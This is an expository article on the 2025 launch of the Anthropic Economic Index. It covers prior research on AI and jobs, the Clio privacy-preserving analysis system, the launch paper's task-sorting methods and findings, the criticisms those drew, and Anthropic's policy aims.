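# The founding and purpose of the Anthropic Economic Index

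## What was known about AI and jobs before February 2025

The Anthropic Economic Index is a research programme that tracks how people use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. Anthropic, the US company that develops the AI model Claude, launched it on 10 February 2025. The Index consists of reports and public datasets, based mainly on records of what people do with Claude rather than on survey answers or forecasts.

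Researchers outside the AI companies had very little usage data, but they had a well-established way of thinking about machines and work, which the Index adopted.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), the paper that launched the Index, traces this approach to 2003 work by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended it with a model in which automation takes over old tasks but can also create new ones for people. In that model, even extensive automation need not reduce the amount of work people have.

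Physical therapists, for example, treat patients with their hands, explain conditions to them, teach them how to care for themselves at home and keep up with research. An AI system that produces text could help with the reading and explaining but not with the hands-on treatment. The job would change, perhaps a lot, but it would not disappear.

To apply this to a whole economy, researchers need a list of tasks. Most use the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database. The version available in early 2023 covered 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. The tasks are fairly specific. For example, one task for online merchants is to email customers to confirm a completed transaction. O\*NET describes existing work in the United States, so it is poorly suited to identifying the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

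### Forecasts, surveys and experiments

Much of the research before 2025 estimated "exposure", which is how far AI could perform or speed up a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. In a well-known 2017 paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and trained a statistical model to predict which other occupations computers could take over. Michael Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks.

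The most influential forecast for language models came from three researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one at the University of Pennsylvania. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 each sorted O\*NET's contents into work that a chatbot could speed up that much directly, work that it could speed up that much only with further software built around it, and all other work. An occupation's score was the share of its tasks in the first group plus half the share in the second. On that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. Higher-paid jobs tended to score higher.

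These numbers depend heavily on how one counts software that did not yet exist. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed without that software, compared with 49% when it was counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses too. Their raters knew language models well but did not come from the occupations they were rating, and barbers, surprisingly, came out as fairly exposed. More importantly, the paper estimated what was technically possible, without predicting when it would happen or distinguishing AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one.

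Surveys could show whether people had started using generative AI. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39% of working-age US adults had used it by August 2024, and that about a quarter used it weekly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in late 2023 that half of workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT. But surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report, and most people could not list every task they had used a chatbot for over the past month. Weekly use could also mean anything from drafting one email to writing most of a program.

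Controlled experiments gave much firmer evidence about cause and effect. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked software developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. The group with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster than the group without it. Other experiments found gains in writing, customer service, translation and legal analysis. But an experiment like this measures one assigned task with one tool at one moment. It doesn't show how often developers choose to use the tool in their own work or what they use it for, and both may well change with the next model.

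Handa and colleagues concluded that none of these methods could track real use across the economy as AI systems improved. They were introducing a rival method, so they had a reason to stress the gap, and their conclusion seems a little too harsh about surveys, which researchers can repeat. It does seem right about detail, since nobody could check month by month which occupational tasks people were bringing to an AI system.

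### Who held the usage data

The companies that run chatbots had the records that could answer this. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, called outsiders' lack of information about how people used chatbots the "use case information gap". Outsiders can study social media because much of what people do there is public, but chatbot conversations are private, and usually only the user and the company have a copy. Companies let outside researchers probe their models for flaws but gave them no information about how customers used the products. Nicholas attributed this to worries about privacy, security, reputation and trade secrets, including the risk that competitors could use a model's outputs to build a cheap copy.

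One remedy Nicholas proposed in that report was for companies to analyse their own logs and publish summary statistics, which is roughly the form the Index later took. Nicholas also warned that such company reports can be opaque about their methods and can serve the company's interests.

There were some public alternatives. WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations, came from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M, of similar size, came from a website where visitors compare models. Neither closely resembles ordinary work, because WildChat contains a large number of requests for image-generator prompts and many LMSYS users were testing what the models would do. Research on company data was rare, though it included an analysis of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent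 research on how people use Claude* (2026) still described data on real-world use as concentrated in a handful of labs.

Even the companies that held the data found it hard to study. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles as Anthropic saw them. Users type in sensitive personal and business information. Employees who read conversations all day face repetitive and sometimes distressing material. Competitors could learn about a company's customers from published figures. Millions of messages arrive daily, so no team could read more than a tiny fraction.

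### The Societal Impacts team

The researchers who took this on belonged to Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. Its founder, Deep Ganguli, was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI when OpenAI described its GPT-3 model in May 2020. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile for The Verge, reports that the speed of progress alarmed Ganguli and that his friend Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to the newly founded Anthropic, offered him a job there. The brief was to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people" in everything from private conversation to geopolitics.

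Ganguli was at first the team's only member, when Anthropic was still purely a research lab. Esin Durmus joined in February 2023, a month before the company released Claude, and her first paper there examined whether chatbots' opinions fairly represent views from around the world. That year the team, then three people, worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on an exercise in which about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans deliberated over rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic compared the results with the written principles it was using for Claude and changed some of those principles. The team has also published on AI's powers of persuasion, on discrimination and on risks to elections.

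Around Claude's release, the team mostly tested models in advance and tried to anticipate how people would use them. Then thousands of people, and later millions, began using the product, and the team could not see how they used it. Field gives this as the reason the team built Clio.

### How Clio works

Anthropic announced Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", on 12 December 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio uses Claude to read and group conversations so that researchers see only aggregates. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

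Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat. In one, a user wants a social media caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio handles it as follows.

1. It extracts attributes of the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A simple program can count some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, such as the topic, Claude has to read the text.
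2. One of these facets is a short summary of what the user wants, here a caption about marketing for small businesses. Claude writes it under instructions to leave out private details.
3. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k clusters, assigning each one to the cluster whose average it lies closest to. Analysts choose k to suit the sample, and it can run to many thousands.
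4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. The caption request ends up in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
5. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, and those into broader ones again. Captions fall under social media content, which falls under digital marketing.

To further protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and Claude checks the finished descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so Anthropic could afford to repeat the analysis regularly.

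### How well it worked

Human reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the requests. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

To test the whole process, the team had Claude generate 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio identified the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of artificial conversations, about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. These are good results, but Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones. Twenty broad topics are also far easier to tell apart than O\*NET's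 thousands of tasks, many of which resemble one another.

The privacy test used a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Claude graded the text at each stage on a five-point scale, from text that could identify an individual to text that could identify nobody. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, meaning details that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the summarising step, and the team found none in the final cluster descriptions. The test relied on a Claude model as the grader, although it had scored 98% on a separate set of 1,237 examples. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that they could not offer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about any one person.

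Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that this limitation matters. They attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice and described mitigations it was exploring.

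Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit of clusters it was about to release. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not adequately rule out their kind of attack, which Anthropic considers possible but wildly impractical. The researchers have not shown a leak from the live system, but the 2024 tests measured accidental disclosure and are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

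### What Anthropic built it for

Clio was a safety tool as well as a research tool from the start. Because it looks for patterns across accounts, it could pick up abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In late September 2024 it exposed a network of automated accounts using Claude to generate spam for search engines, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also used it to look for unforeseen problems after Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. It showed that Anthropic's existing filters had missed some sexually explicit translations and wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

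Privacy protections are looser for safety investigations. Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check to them, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues opened their paper by asking, among other things, which AI capabilities people were adopting most in the economy. They first answered this using a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans in October 2024. Web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of the conversations, education for more than 7%, and business strategy and operations for nearly 6%. Clio, the system they used to analyze the conversations, could not show what people did with the output afterwards. Its categories also came from the conversations themselves, so nobody could yet compare them with employment or wage statistics. That comparison required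 sorting the conversations by O\*NET task, which Anthropic did in the launch paper two months later.

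## What Anthropic released on 10 February 2025

Anthropic published an announcement on its website, the launch paper, a dataset anyone could download, and a form for researchers to comment on the data and suggest further work. In the announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the new method the project's most important contribution.

The paper's 15 authors all worked at Anthropic. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods, and Kunal Handa led the experiments. Miles McCain built the technical infrastructure and worked with Handa on the system that sorts conversations into tasks. Deep Ganguli gave detailed guidance throughout.

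The authors thanked 14 outsiders, most of them economists, for comments on early findings and drafts. Two of them, Anders Humlum and Michael Webb, had written studies described above. The others included Michael Kremer, John List, Robert Seamans, Molly Kinder, Ethan Mollick and Anton Korinek. Korinek later co-wrote an Anthropic survey study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Such comments are not a formal review, and the acknowledgements don't show what the authors changed in response.

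Anthropic put the data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Only two files in Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* contained new data. One gave the percentage of conversations involving each O\*NET task, and the other gave the percentage in each of five types of interaction. The remaining files held public statistics on jobs and wages, along with code for redrawing the charts. The licences let anyone reuse all the files if they credited the source.

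Outsiders could use these files to check how Anthropic mapped tasks to occupations, or to group the tasks differently, but not to check how Claude had sorted the conversations. They also could not see which tasks people were automating, because the file on types of interaction combined all tasks.

### Sorting conversations into tasks

The full list of O\*NET tasks was too long for Claude to read at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks in a tree. They used embeddings to group similar tasks, about 40 at a time, and had Claude propose broader categories for them. The tree had 12 categories at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom.

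1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers yes or no to whether it "possibly" involves an occupational task. Conversations that get a "no" drop out.
2. Claude picks the best-fitting of the 12 top categories, then the best option within that category, and so on down to a single O\*NET task.
3. The team discards any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, both to protect privacy and to reduce statistical noise.
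4. If several occupations share a task, each one gets an equal part of its conversations.

To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, suppose Claude assigns 900 conversations to a document-editing task that O\*NET lists under technical writers, editors and archivists. Each occupation gets 300. Claude also assigns 200 conversations to a task that only technical writers have, for a total of 500. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, technical writers would account for 5% of use. The three occupations split the 900 equally even if the country has ten times as many editors as archivists, and even if all 900 conversations came from students.

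If Claude chooses wrongly at the top of the tree, it cannot correct the mistake further down. Many conversations also fit more than one task, but the team reported similar results when it allowed up to three tasks per conversation.

### One million conversations or four million?

The paper's abstract refers to "over four million" conversations, but the main analysis of tasks used one million, from 16 to 23 December 2024. These came from Claude's free plan and Pro, its paid plan for individuals.

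Handa and colleagues do not explain the larger figure. They may have added up the samples for the five analyses listed in their appendix, which total 4.5 million. However, the analyses of tasks, wages and types of interaction each list one million conversations from the same week. These were probably the same conversations, since the team calculated the wage results from the occupation counts and matched types of interaction to tasks. If so, the five analyses cover at most 2.5 million different conversations. The larger figure may also include a separate sample of about 2.8 million that the team used for a cross-check, which would bring the total above four million.

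The best-known findings come from a single week just before Christmas. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that a week might not represent longer periods. The timing could well matter, since Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

### What people used Claude for

Computing dominated. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations, about 11 times their share of US workers. The announcement included these comparisons:

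| Occupational group | Share of conversations | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Transportation and material moving | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The arts and media conversations were mostly about writing and editing. Education came third, with 9.3% of conversations.

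Handa and colleagues also measured how many of each occupation's tasks appeared in the data. About 36% of occupations had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and 4% in at least three quarters. For example, people used Claude for 50% of marketing managers' tasks, including market research and strategy but not coordinating trade shows.

A task counted as used if it appeared in at least 15 conversations out of a million, and the people in those conversations may not have held the job in question. These percentages therefore don't show how many people in an occupation use AI. They also depend on the size of the sample, because more tasks would pass the threshold in a sample of ten million even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

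Use was highest for occupations in the top quarter of the wage range, such as computer programmers and web developers. It was low at both extremes, which include shampooers and obstetricians, who work largely with their hands. Similarly, occupations that typically require a four-year degree had 1.5 times as many conversations as their share of occupations would predict, while those that mostly require an advanced degree had 0.58 times as many. These figures describe the occupations linked to the tasks, since Anthropic did not know what its users earned or had studied.

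Two smaller analyses covered the skills Claude displayed and the models people used. Active listening ranked second among the skills, which Handa and colleagues attributed to Claude's tendency to rephrase requests and ask clarifying questions. People used Claude 3.5 Sonnet relatively more for coding and the older Claude 3 Opus relatively more for creative and educational work.

### Automation and augmentation

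The paper also classified how people worked with Claude. It defined automation as use in which Claude performs the task with little human involvement, and augmentation as use in which a person works with Claude. Automation made up 43% of conversations and consisted of two types:

- Directive (27.8%): the user hands over a whole task with little further discussion, such as putting a technical document into a particular format.
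- Feedback loop (14.8%): the user reports back what happened when they tried Claude's answer. Nearly all of these conversations were about code, with users pasting in one error message after another.

Augmentation made up the other 57% and consisted of three:

- Task iteration (31.3%): the user and Claude refine a piece of work together, such as a marketing strategy.
- Learning (23.3%): the user wants an explanation rather than a finished product.
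- Validation (2.8%): the user asks Claude to check work they have already done. Most of these conversations involved translations.

Claude chose the type that appeared most often in each conversation and was instructed to answer "None" liberally when the type was unclear. The five published shares add up to 100%, so they must exclude the unclear conversations. The paper does not report how many there were.

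The boundary between the two groups is debatable. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed the paper in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. Fradkin thought feedback loops looked a lot like task iteration. If they counted as augmentation, the split would be about 72% augmentation to 28% automation. Fradkin also pointed out that somebody, presumably the user, had written the document that Claude was asked to format.

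Benzell liked the five types but objected strongly to the two labels. He thought "automation" should mean a technology that reduces demand for labour, and the style of a conversation cannot show whether a technology does that. The cotton gin automated the removal of seeds from cotton, but it greatly increased demand for slave labour in the American South because it made cotton much cheaper to produce. This seems right to me as a warning about the labels, but the five types are still useful for describing how people behave in a chat.

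### Comparison with earlier forecasts

Handa and colleagues compared their results with two of the forecasts described earlier. Webb had predicted that exposure would be highest at around the 90th percentile of wages, but use of Claude peaked somewhat lower. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated that 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected. Handa and colleagues found that Claude was used for at least 10% of the tasks in about 57% of occupations. Claude was also used less in healthcare and more in science than Eloundou and colleagues had predicted.

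Handa and colleagues described the 57% as lower than the forecast but possibly heading towards it. That comparison is weak because the forecast was a share of workers, while the 57% is a share of occupations, which vary greatly in size. The forecast also concerned what was technically possible, whereas the 57% reflects one week's use of one company's chatbot. The findings on healthcare and science are more informative, because they show where use departed from expectations.

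### How accurate was the sorting?

The team checked 150 of Claude's task assignments by hand. They judged 95.3% acceptable at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of individual O\*NET tasks. In another check of 150 examples, they agreed with Claude's choice among the five types of interaction 90.7% of the time.

Handa and colleagues used conversations on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy let researchers read those. They acknowledged that these conversations probably differ from ordinary ones, but considered them a better guide than public datasets. The samples were also small, so even if they had been random, the true rate behind the 86% could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 91%.

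Benzell thought 150 was too few, and particularly doubted the figures on how many of an occupation's tasks showed use. A 14% error rate would misplace around 140,000 conversations in a sample of a million, and a task needs only 15 conversations to count. Fradkin trusted the sorting for common tasks such as programming but not for rare ones, and suggested testing thresholds of 100 or 1,000.

The paper's cross-check supports Fradkin's distinction. The team used Clio to group the separate sample of 2.8 million conversations into clusters, then matched whole clusters, instead of single conversations, to O\*NET tasks. The correlation between the two methods was at least 0.95 for broad occupational groups (1 would be perfect agreement). The lowest correlations were 0.70 for individual occupations and 0.47 for individual tasks. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the samples covered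 different dates and the second included conversations unrelated to work. But Handa and colleagues mainly attributed it to O\*NET, which lists many nearly identical tasks, such as two versions of finding the cause of a computer fault.

The 37.2% figure for computing describes that week's conversations fairly reliably. The 36% and 4% figures are much less reliable because they depend on exactly which tasks passed a low threshold.

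### Who was asking, and why

Anthropic did not know its users' occupations. In one of the paper's examples, a user's game keeps crashing on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. The method assigns this to a task about modifying software to improve its performance, and therefore to a computing occupation. Benzell replied that this was clearly somebody playing a video game, and that the paper should have dropped the word "economic" from its title. Fradkin had also asked Claude to referee the paper, and Claude's harshest report began with much the same objection.

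Handa and colleagues had anticipated this, stating that a conversation's occupational label does not mean the user works in that field. After screening, they classified 23% of the conversations as unrelated to work and between 5% and 10% as coursework. They added that most of the non-work conversations still matched occupational tasks, as when somebody planning their own diet asks a question a dietitian might answer. This shows that the labels describe the content reasonably well, but not that the conversations were part of anyone's job. The screening could not have established that either, because its only criterion was whether a conversation "possibly" involved an occupational task.

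The missing information also affects which tasks Claude picks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared the launch data and similar data from OpenAI and Microsoft with a national survey that recorded US workers' occupations. They argue that an O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. A lawyer and a scientist may both ask a chatbot to edit a document, but one is drafting a contract and the other is writing up research. A model given only the text tends to choose a task with a generic name. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

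Some difference was to be expected, since the survey counted workers rather than conversations and asked only about the ten most important tasks in each occupation. Still, Bick and colleagues make a good case that chat data suit broader categories. OpenAI and Microsoft chose such categories for their studies. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that both matched conversations to O\*NET's "intermediate work activities", of which there are only 332.

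### One chatbot, without its business customers

Anthropic acknowledged the limits of studying only Claude. It expected coding to be overrepresented because it advertised the model for coding, and it did not present the results as typical of AI use in general. Claude also could not generate images, so designers and artists had less reason to use it.

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It tried to repeat the analysis with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Like the launch paper, it found surprisingly little use for legal work, but it gave the greatest weight to the arts and found relatively less use for education. The result for the arts may partly reflect WildChat's many requests for image-generator prompts, so neither dataset is a neutral standard.

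The launch paper also left out everyone who used Claude through a business plan or through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Handa and colleagues explained that they were studying individual use. Fradkin thought this was a serious gap because so much professional use goes through the API. Anthropic's announcement said it had filtered out conversations unrelated to work, but that did not make up for the missing business and API data.

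Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested both problems using data from several releases of the Index and from Microsoft's Copilot. Computing accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones. Leaving out business customers is therefore unlikely to explain computing's high share in the launch paper, and including them might well have raised it.

The consequences were more serious when Yin and Ogut used the data to estimate AI's effect on employment. They combined each occupation's share of conversations with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and examined how employment had changed since ChatGPT appeared. Switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the direction of the estimated effect in every release that had both. When they adjusted the Claude data to match the occupations of the US workforce, the estimate shrank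 by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They still consider such data informative about people who already use AI. The launch paper did not estimate effects on employment, so this is mainly a problem for researchers who use its data to do so.

### After the chat

Anthropic could see what Claude wrote but not what people did with it. A user might paste in Claude's code unchanged, check it carefully or ignore it. Handa and colleagues noted that people may edit Claude's answers elsewhere, which would make some apparent automation really augmentation. They concluded that the true share of augmentation could be higher than 57%. It could also be lower, because somebody who spends an hour refining a marketing plan with Claude counts as augmented even if they would otherwise have paid a consultant to write it.

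The number of conversations also shows little about their value. Fradkin gave the example of using Claude to interpret medical results, which was worth more to him than tasks he used it for far more often. He most wanted a measure of success, because the launch data counted a conversation that solved a problem the same as one that wasted the user's time. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic added estimates of whether Claude had succeeded and whether people were using it for work, study or personal reasons.

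## Why Anthropic said it launched the Index, and the doubts raised

Anthropic gave four reasons for starting the Index. They appear in the announcement, the launch paper and an interview that Deep Ganguli and Jack Clark, then the company's head of policy, gave to the news site Axios.

### The stated aims

The most ambitious aim was to give governments time to prepare. Handa and colleagues wrote that early evidence of how people use AI would give policymakers and civil society "crucial lead time". Employment statistics show a disruption only after people have lost work. Usage data might show it sooner, because companies presumably try AI on a task before they reorganise a department around it. Handa and colleagues proposed tracking how many occupations use AI and for how many of their tasks. If automation rose quickly in one field, a government could prepare help for its workers.

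Anthropic also wanted to give researchers data they could not collect themselves. Ganguli said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* that the team would "love more eyes on this problem".

In the same interview, Clark said a broader aim was to find ways for AI companies to become "legible to the rest of the world", partly through public statements and partly through data. Clark said a carmaker knows how fast a new model can go, but an AI company releases a system without knowing everything it can do, which is a good reason to watch how people use it.

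Finally, Axios reported that Anthropic hoped other companies would publish similar information. The first aim depends heavily on this one. Handa and colleagues expected a broader picture to emerge only as others shared their data. A government that relied only on Claude's records could miss disruption in fields whose workers prefer ChatGPT.

Clark gave a fuller explanation in June 2026 on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in the episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He said Anthropic was practising for a sudden jump in the use of AI. Within a year or two, he expected to show a policymaker a graph that had "suddenly become very steep in some part of the economy", and he hoped the policymaker would act. This helps to explain why Anthropic tied its data to occupations. A labour ministry can't do much with the news that chats about spreadsheets have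 doubled. But if the increase matches the tasks of payroll clerks, the ministry knows whose jobs to look at, and it can look up how many clerks there are and what they earn in official statistics.

### Evidence and policy proposals

In the announcement, Anthropic said that its research provided data but no "policy prescriptions", and that decisions about how to prepare would also have to draw on values and many people's experience. Yet in the paper released the same day, Handa and colleagues said they hoped to work with policymakers, economists and others "to develop policy proposals that will spread the benefits of AI".

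The two statements are compatible, since a research team can publish figures without recommending anything while its employer takes part in policy debates. But the separation was never strict, because Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both co-wrote the paper. In March 2026 Clark took charge of the Anthropic Institute, a new research division. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, the institute includes the Societal Impacts team and the company's economists.

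By June 2026 Anthropic was also publishing policy proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures depending on the severity of disruption. For a scenario with 5% unemployment, these include training grants, changes to occupational licensing and wage insurance, which typically tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The company's 2026 framework for US economic policy cites an Index report as evidence that Americans use Claude more than people in any other country, when explaining why Anthropic started with the United States. None of this breaks the launch disclaimer, which was about the research, but it does mean that the Index's evidence comes from a company with policies to promote.

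### Paris and Washington

Anthropic launched the Index on the first day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. In a statement Anthropic published when the summit closed, Amodei called the event a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency about security risks, keeping democracies ahead in AI, and economic change. He wrote that Anthropic had released the Index that week because monitoring the economic effects of today's systems was "a first step". He wanted governments to use their "much greater resources" for similar monitoring, and eventually to adopt policies that would share the benefits of AI widely.

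The urgency came from how soon Anthropic expected powerful AI. Amodei expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) described "powerful AI" in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was gathering ideas for a national AI plan. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots. The company thought they could arrive as soon as late 2026. If so, a government that waited for the effects to appear in its ordinary statistics would have very little time to respond.

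Anthropic described the Index in the submission and suggested ways for the government to improve its own data:

- The American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days, should ask about AI use. It should separate personal from professional use and record the types of task and the systems involved.
- The Annual Business Survey should ask companies in more detail which kinds of AI they use and for which tasks, with language models listed separately.
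- The Annual Business Survey should also collect more data on the tasks workers perform, in a form compatible with O\*NET.

These requests were sensible because meeting them would fill gaps that Anthropic could not fill by itself. The company couldn't tell whether a Claude user was at work, and its method didn't account for how much time workers spend on each task. Better public surveys would also help outsiders check Anthropic's claims.

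But most of the submission was about other matters, and some of its proposals would have benefited Anthropic directly. Anthropic urged the government to identify every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. US government agencies were already Anthropic customers. The company also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese competitors.

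The belief in rapid AI progress behind the Index is much more common inside Anthropic than outside it. Sacher and colleagues reported in October 2026 that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Staff see new models early, which should help them judge, but people who expect rapid progress are probably also more likely to join an AI company.

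### Would jobs "evolve rather than disappear"?

The announcement was surprisingly reassuring given this urgency. Anthropic listed the lean towards augmentation among its main findings, and Axios opened its story by reporting that people used AI more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper. Anthropic also suggested that most current jobs might "evolve rather than disappear".

That suggestion depended on people continuing to use AI for only certain tasks, and on only a few occupations coming to use it for the vast majority of their tasks. Handa and colleagues wrote that if use instead kept spreading across tasks with no sign of levelling off, a "more comprehensive workplace transition" might be possible.

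On Justified Posteriors, Andrey Fradkin doubted that the paper claimed to map AI's future impact. Seth Benzell replied that Anthropic had still called it an economic index, and would have had less to defend with a name like "Anthropic Usage Index".

Even if both conditions hold, the inference is weaker than it looks, because an occupation can survive while employing far fewer people. Suppose 20 bookkeepers spend half their time on tasks that AI lets them do twice as fast. The same work now needs only 15 people. All 20 keep their jobs if bookkeeping becomes cheaper and clients buy a third more of it, but five may lose theirs if clients want no more than before. The occupation evolves in both cases, and the bookkeepers' conversations with Claude could look the same. The outcome depends on demand for bookkeeping, which the Index does not measure.

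The split between augmentation and automation has a similar problem, because the person who loses work may not be the person in the conversation. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, whether a model that replaced Furman's research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it was both, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI Toward Augmenting Workers* (2026). If Furman refined the research with Claude over several messages, the Index would record augmentation, and the assistant would not appear in the data. Anthropic's announcement therefore went too far in saying that AI "was not being used to replace people" in the conversations it counted as augmentation.

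*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article, quotes Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time. Mishkin said that watching a company redesign its workflow to eliminate an outsourced worker will show that the worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent, but chat records will not.

So researchers can infer almost nothing about employment from a count of conversations alone. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that heavy use in an occupation could indicate either productivity gains or displacement. But a count can help researchers decide whose employment to watch. In a study of labour market impacts, Anthropic estimated which occupations were most exposed by combining Index data with O\*NET and measures of what AI could do in theory. Researchers can then compare what happens to workers in those occupations with what happens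 to other workers.

The company called this an early-warning system and found "limited evidence" of any effect on joblessness so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). McCrory and colleague Maxim Massenkoff said they wanted to lay the groundwork "before meaningful effects have emerged". This is a more realistic way to provide lead time, since it tracks employment as well as use. The results still depend on which usage data are included, as Yin and Ogut's reversed estimate showed.

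### Amodei's warnings about job losses

In May 2025, three months after the launch, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged companies and policymakers to stop "sugarcoating" the risk.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes how Amodei's position changed after that. In January 2026 Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he was milder, suggesting that if AI automated 90% of a job, the remaining 10% would expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology, and called for government responses such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

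The launch paper differs from Amodei's predictions in May partly because it described how people used Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, whereas he was predicting the effects of much more capable systems. He had already warned of what could be "the largest change to the global labor market in human history" in the Paris statement, published in the same week as the Index. But anyone who read only the Index announcement would have had little idea that Anthropic's chief executive expected anything of the kind.

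The differences became clearer in July 2026, when McCrory published an essay on 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. He saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, and workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude had fared no worse on unemployment than other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, although he noted that hiring of young people in highly exposed occupations had weakened.

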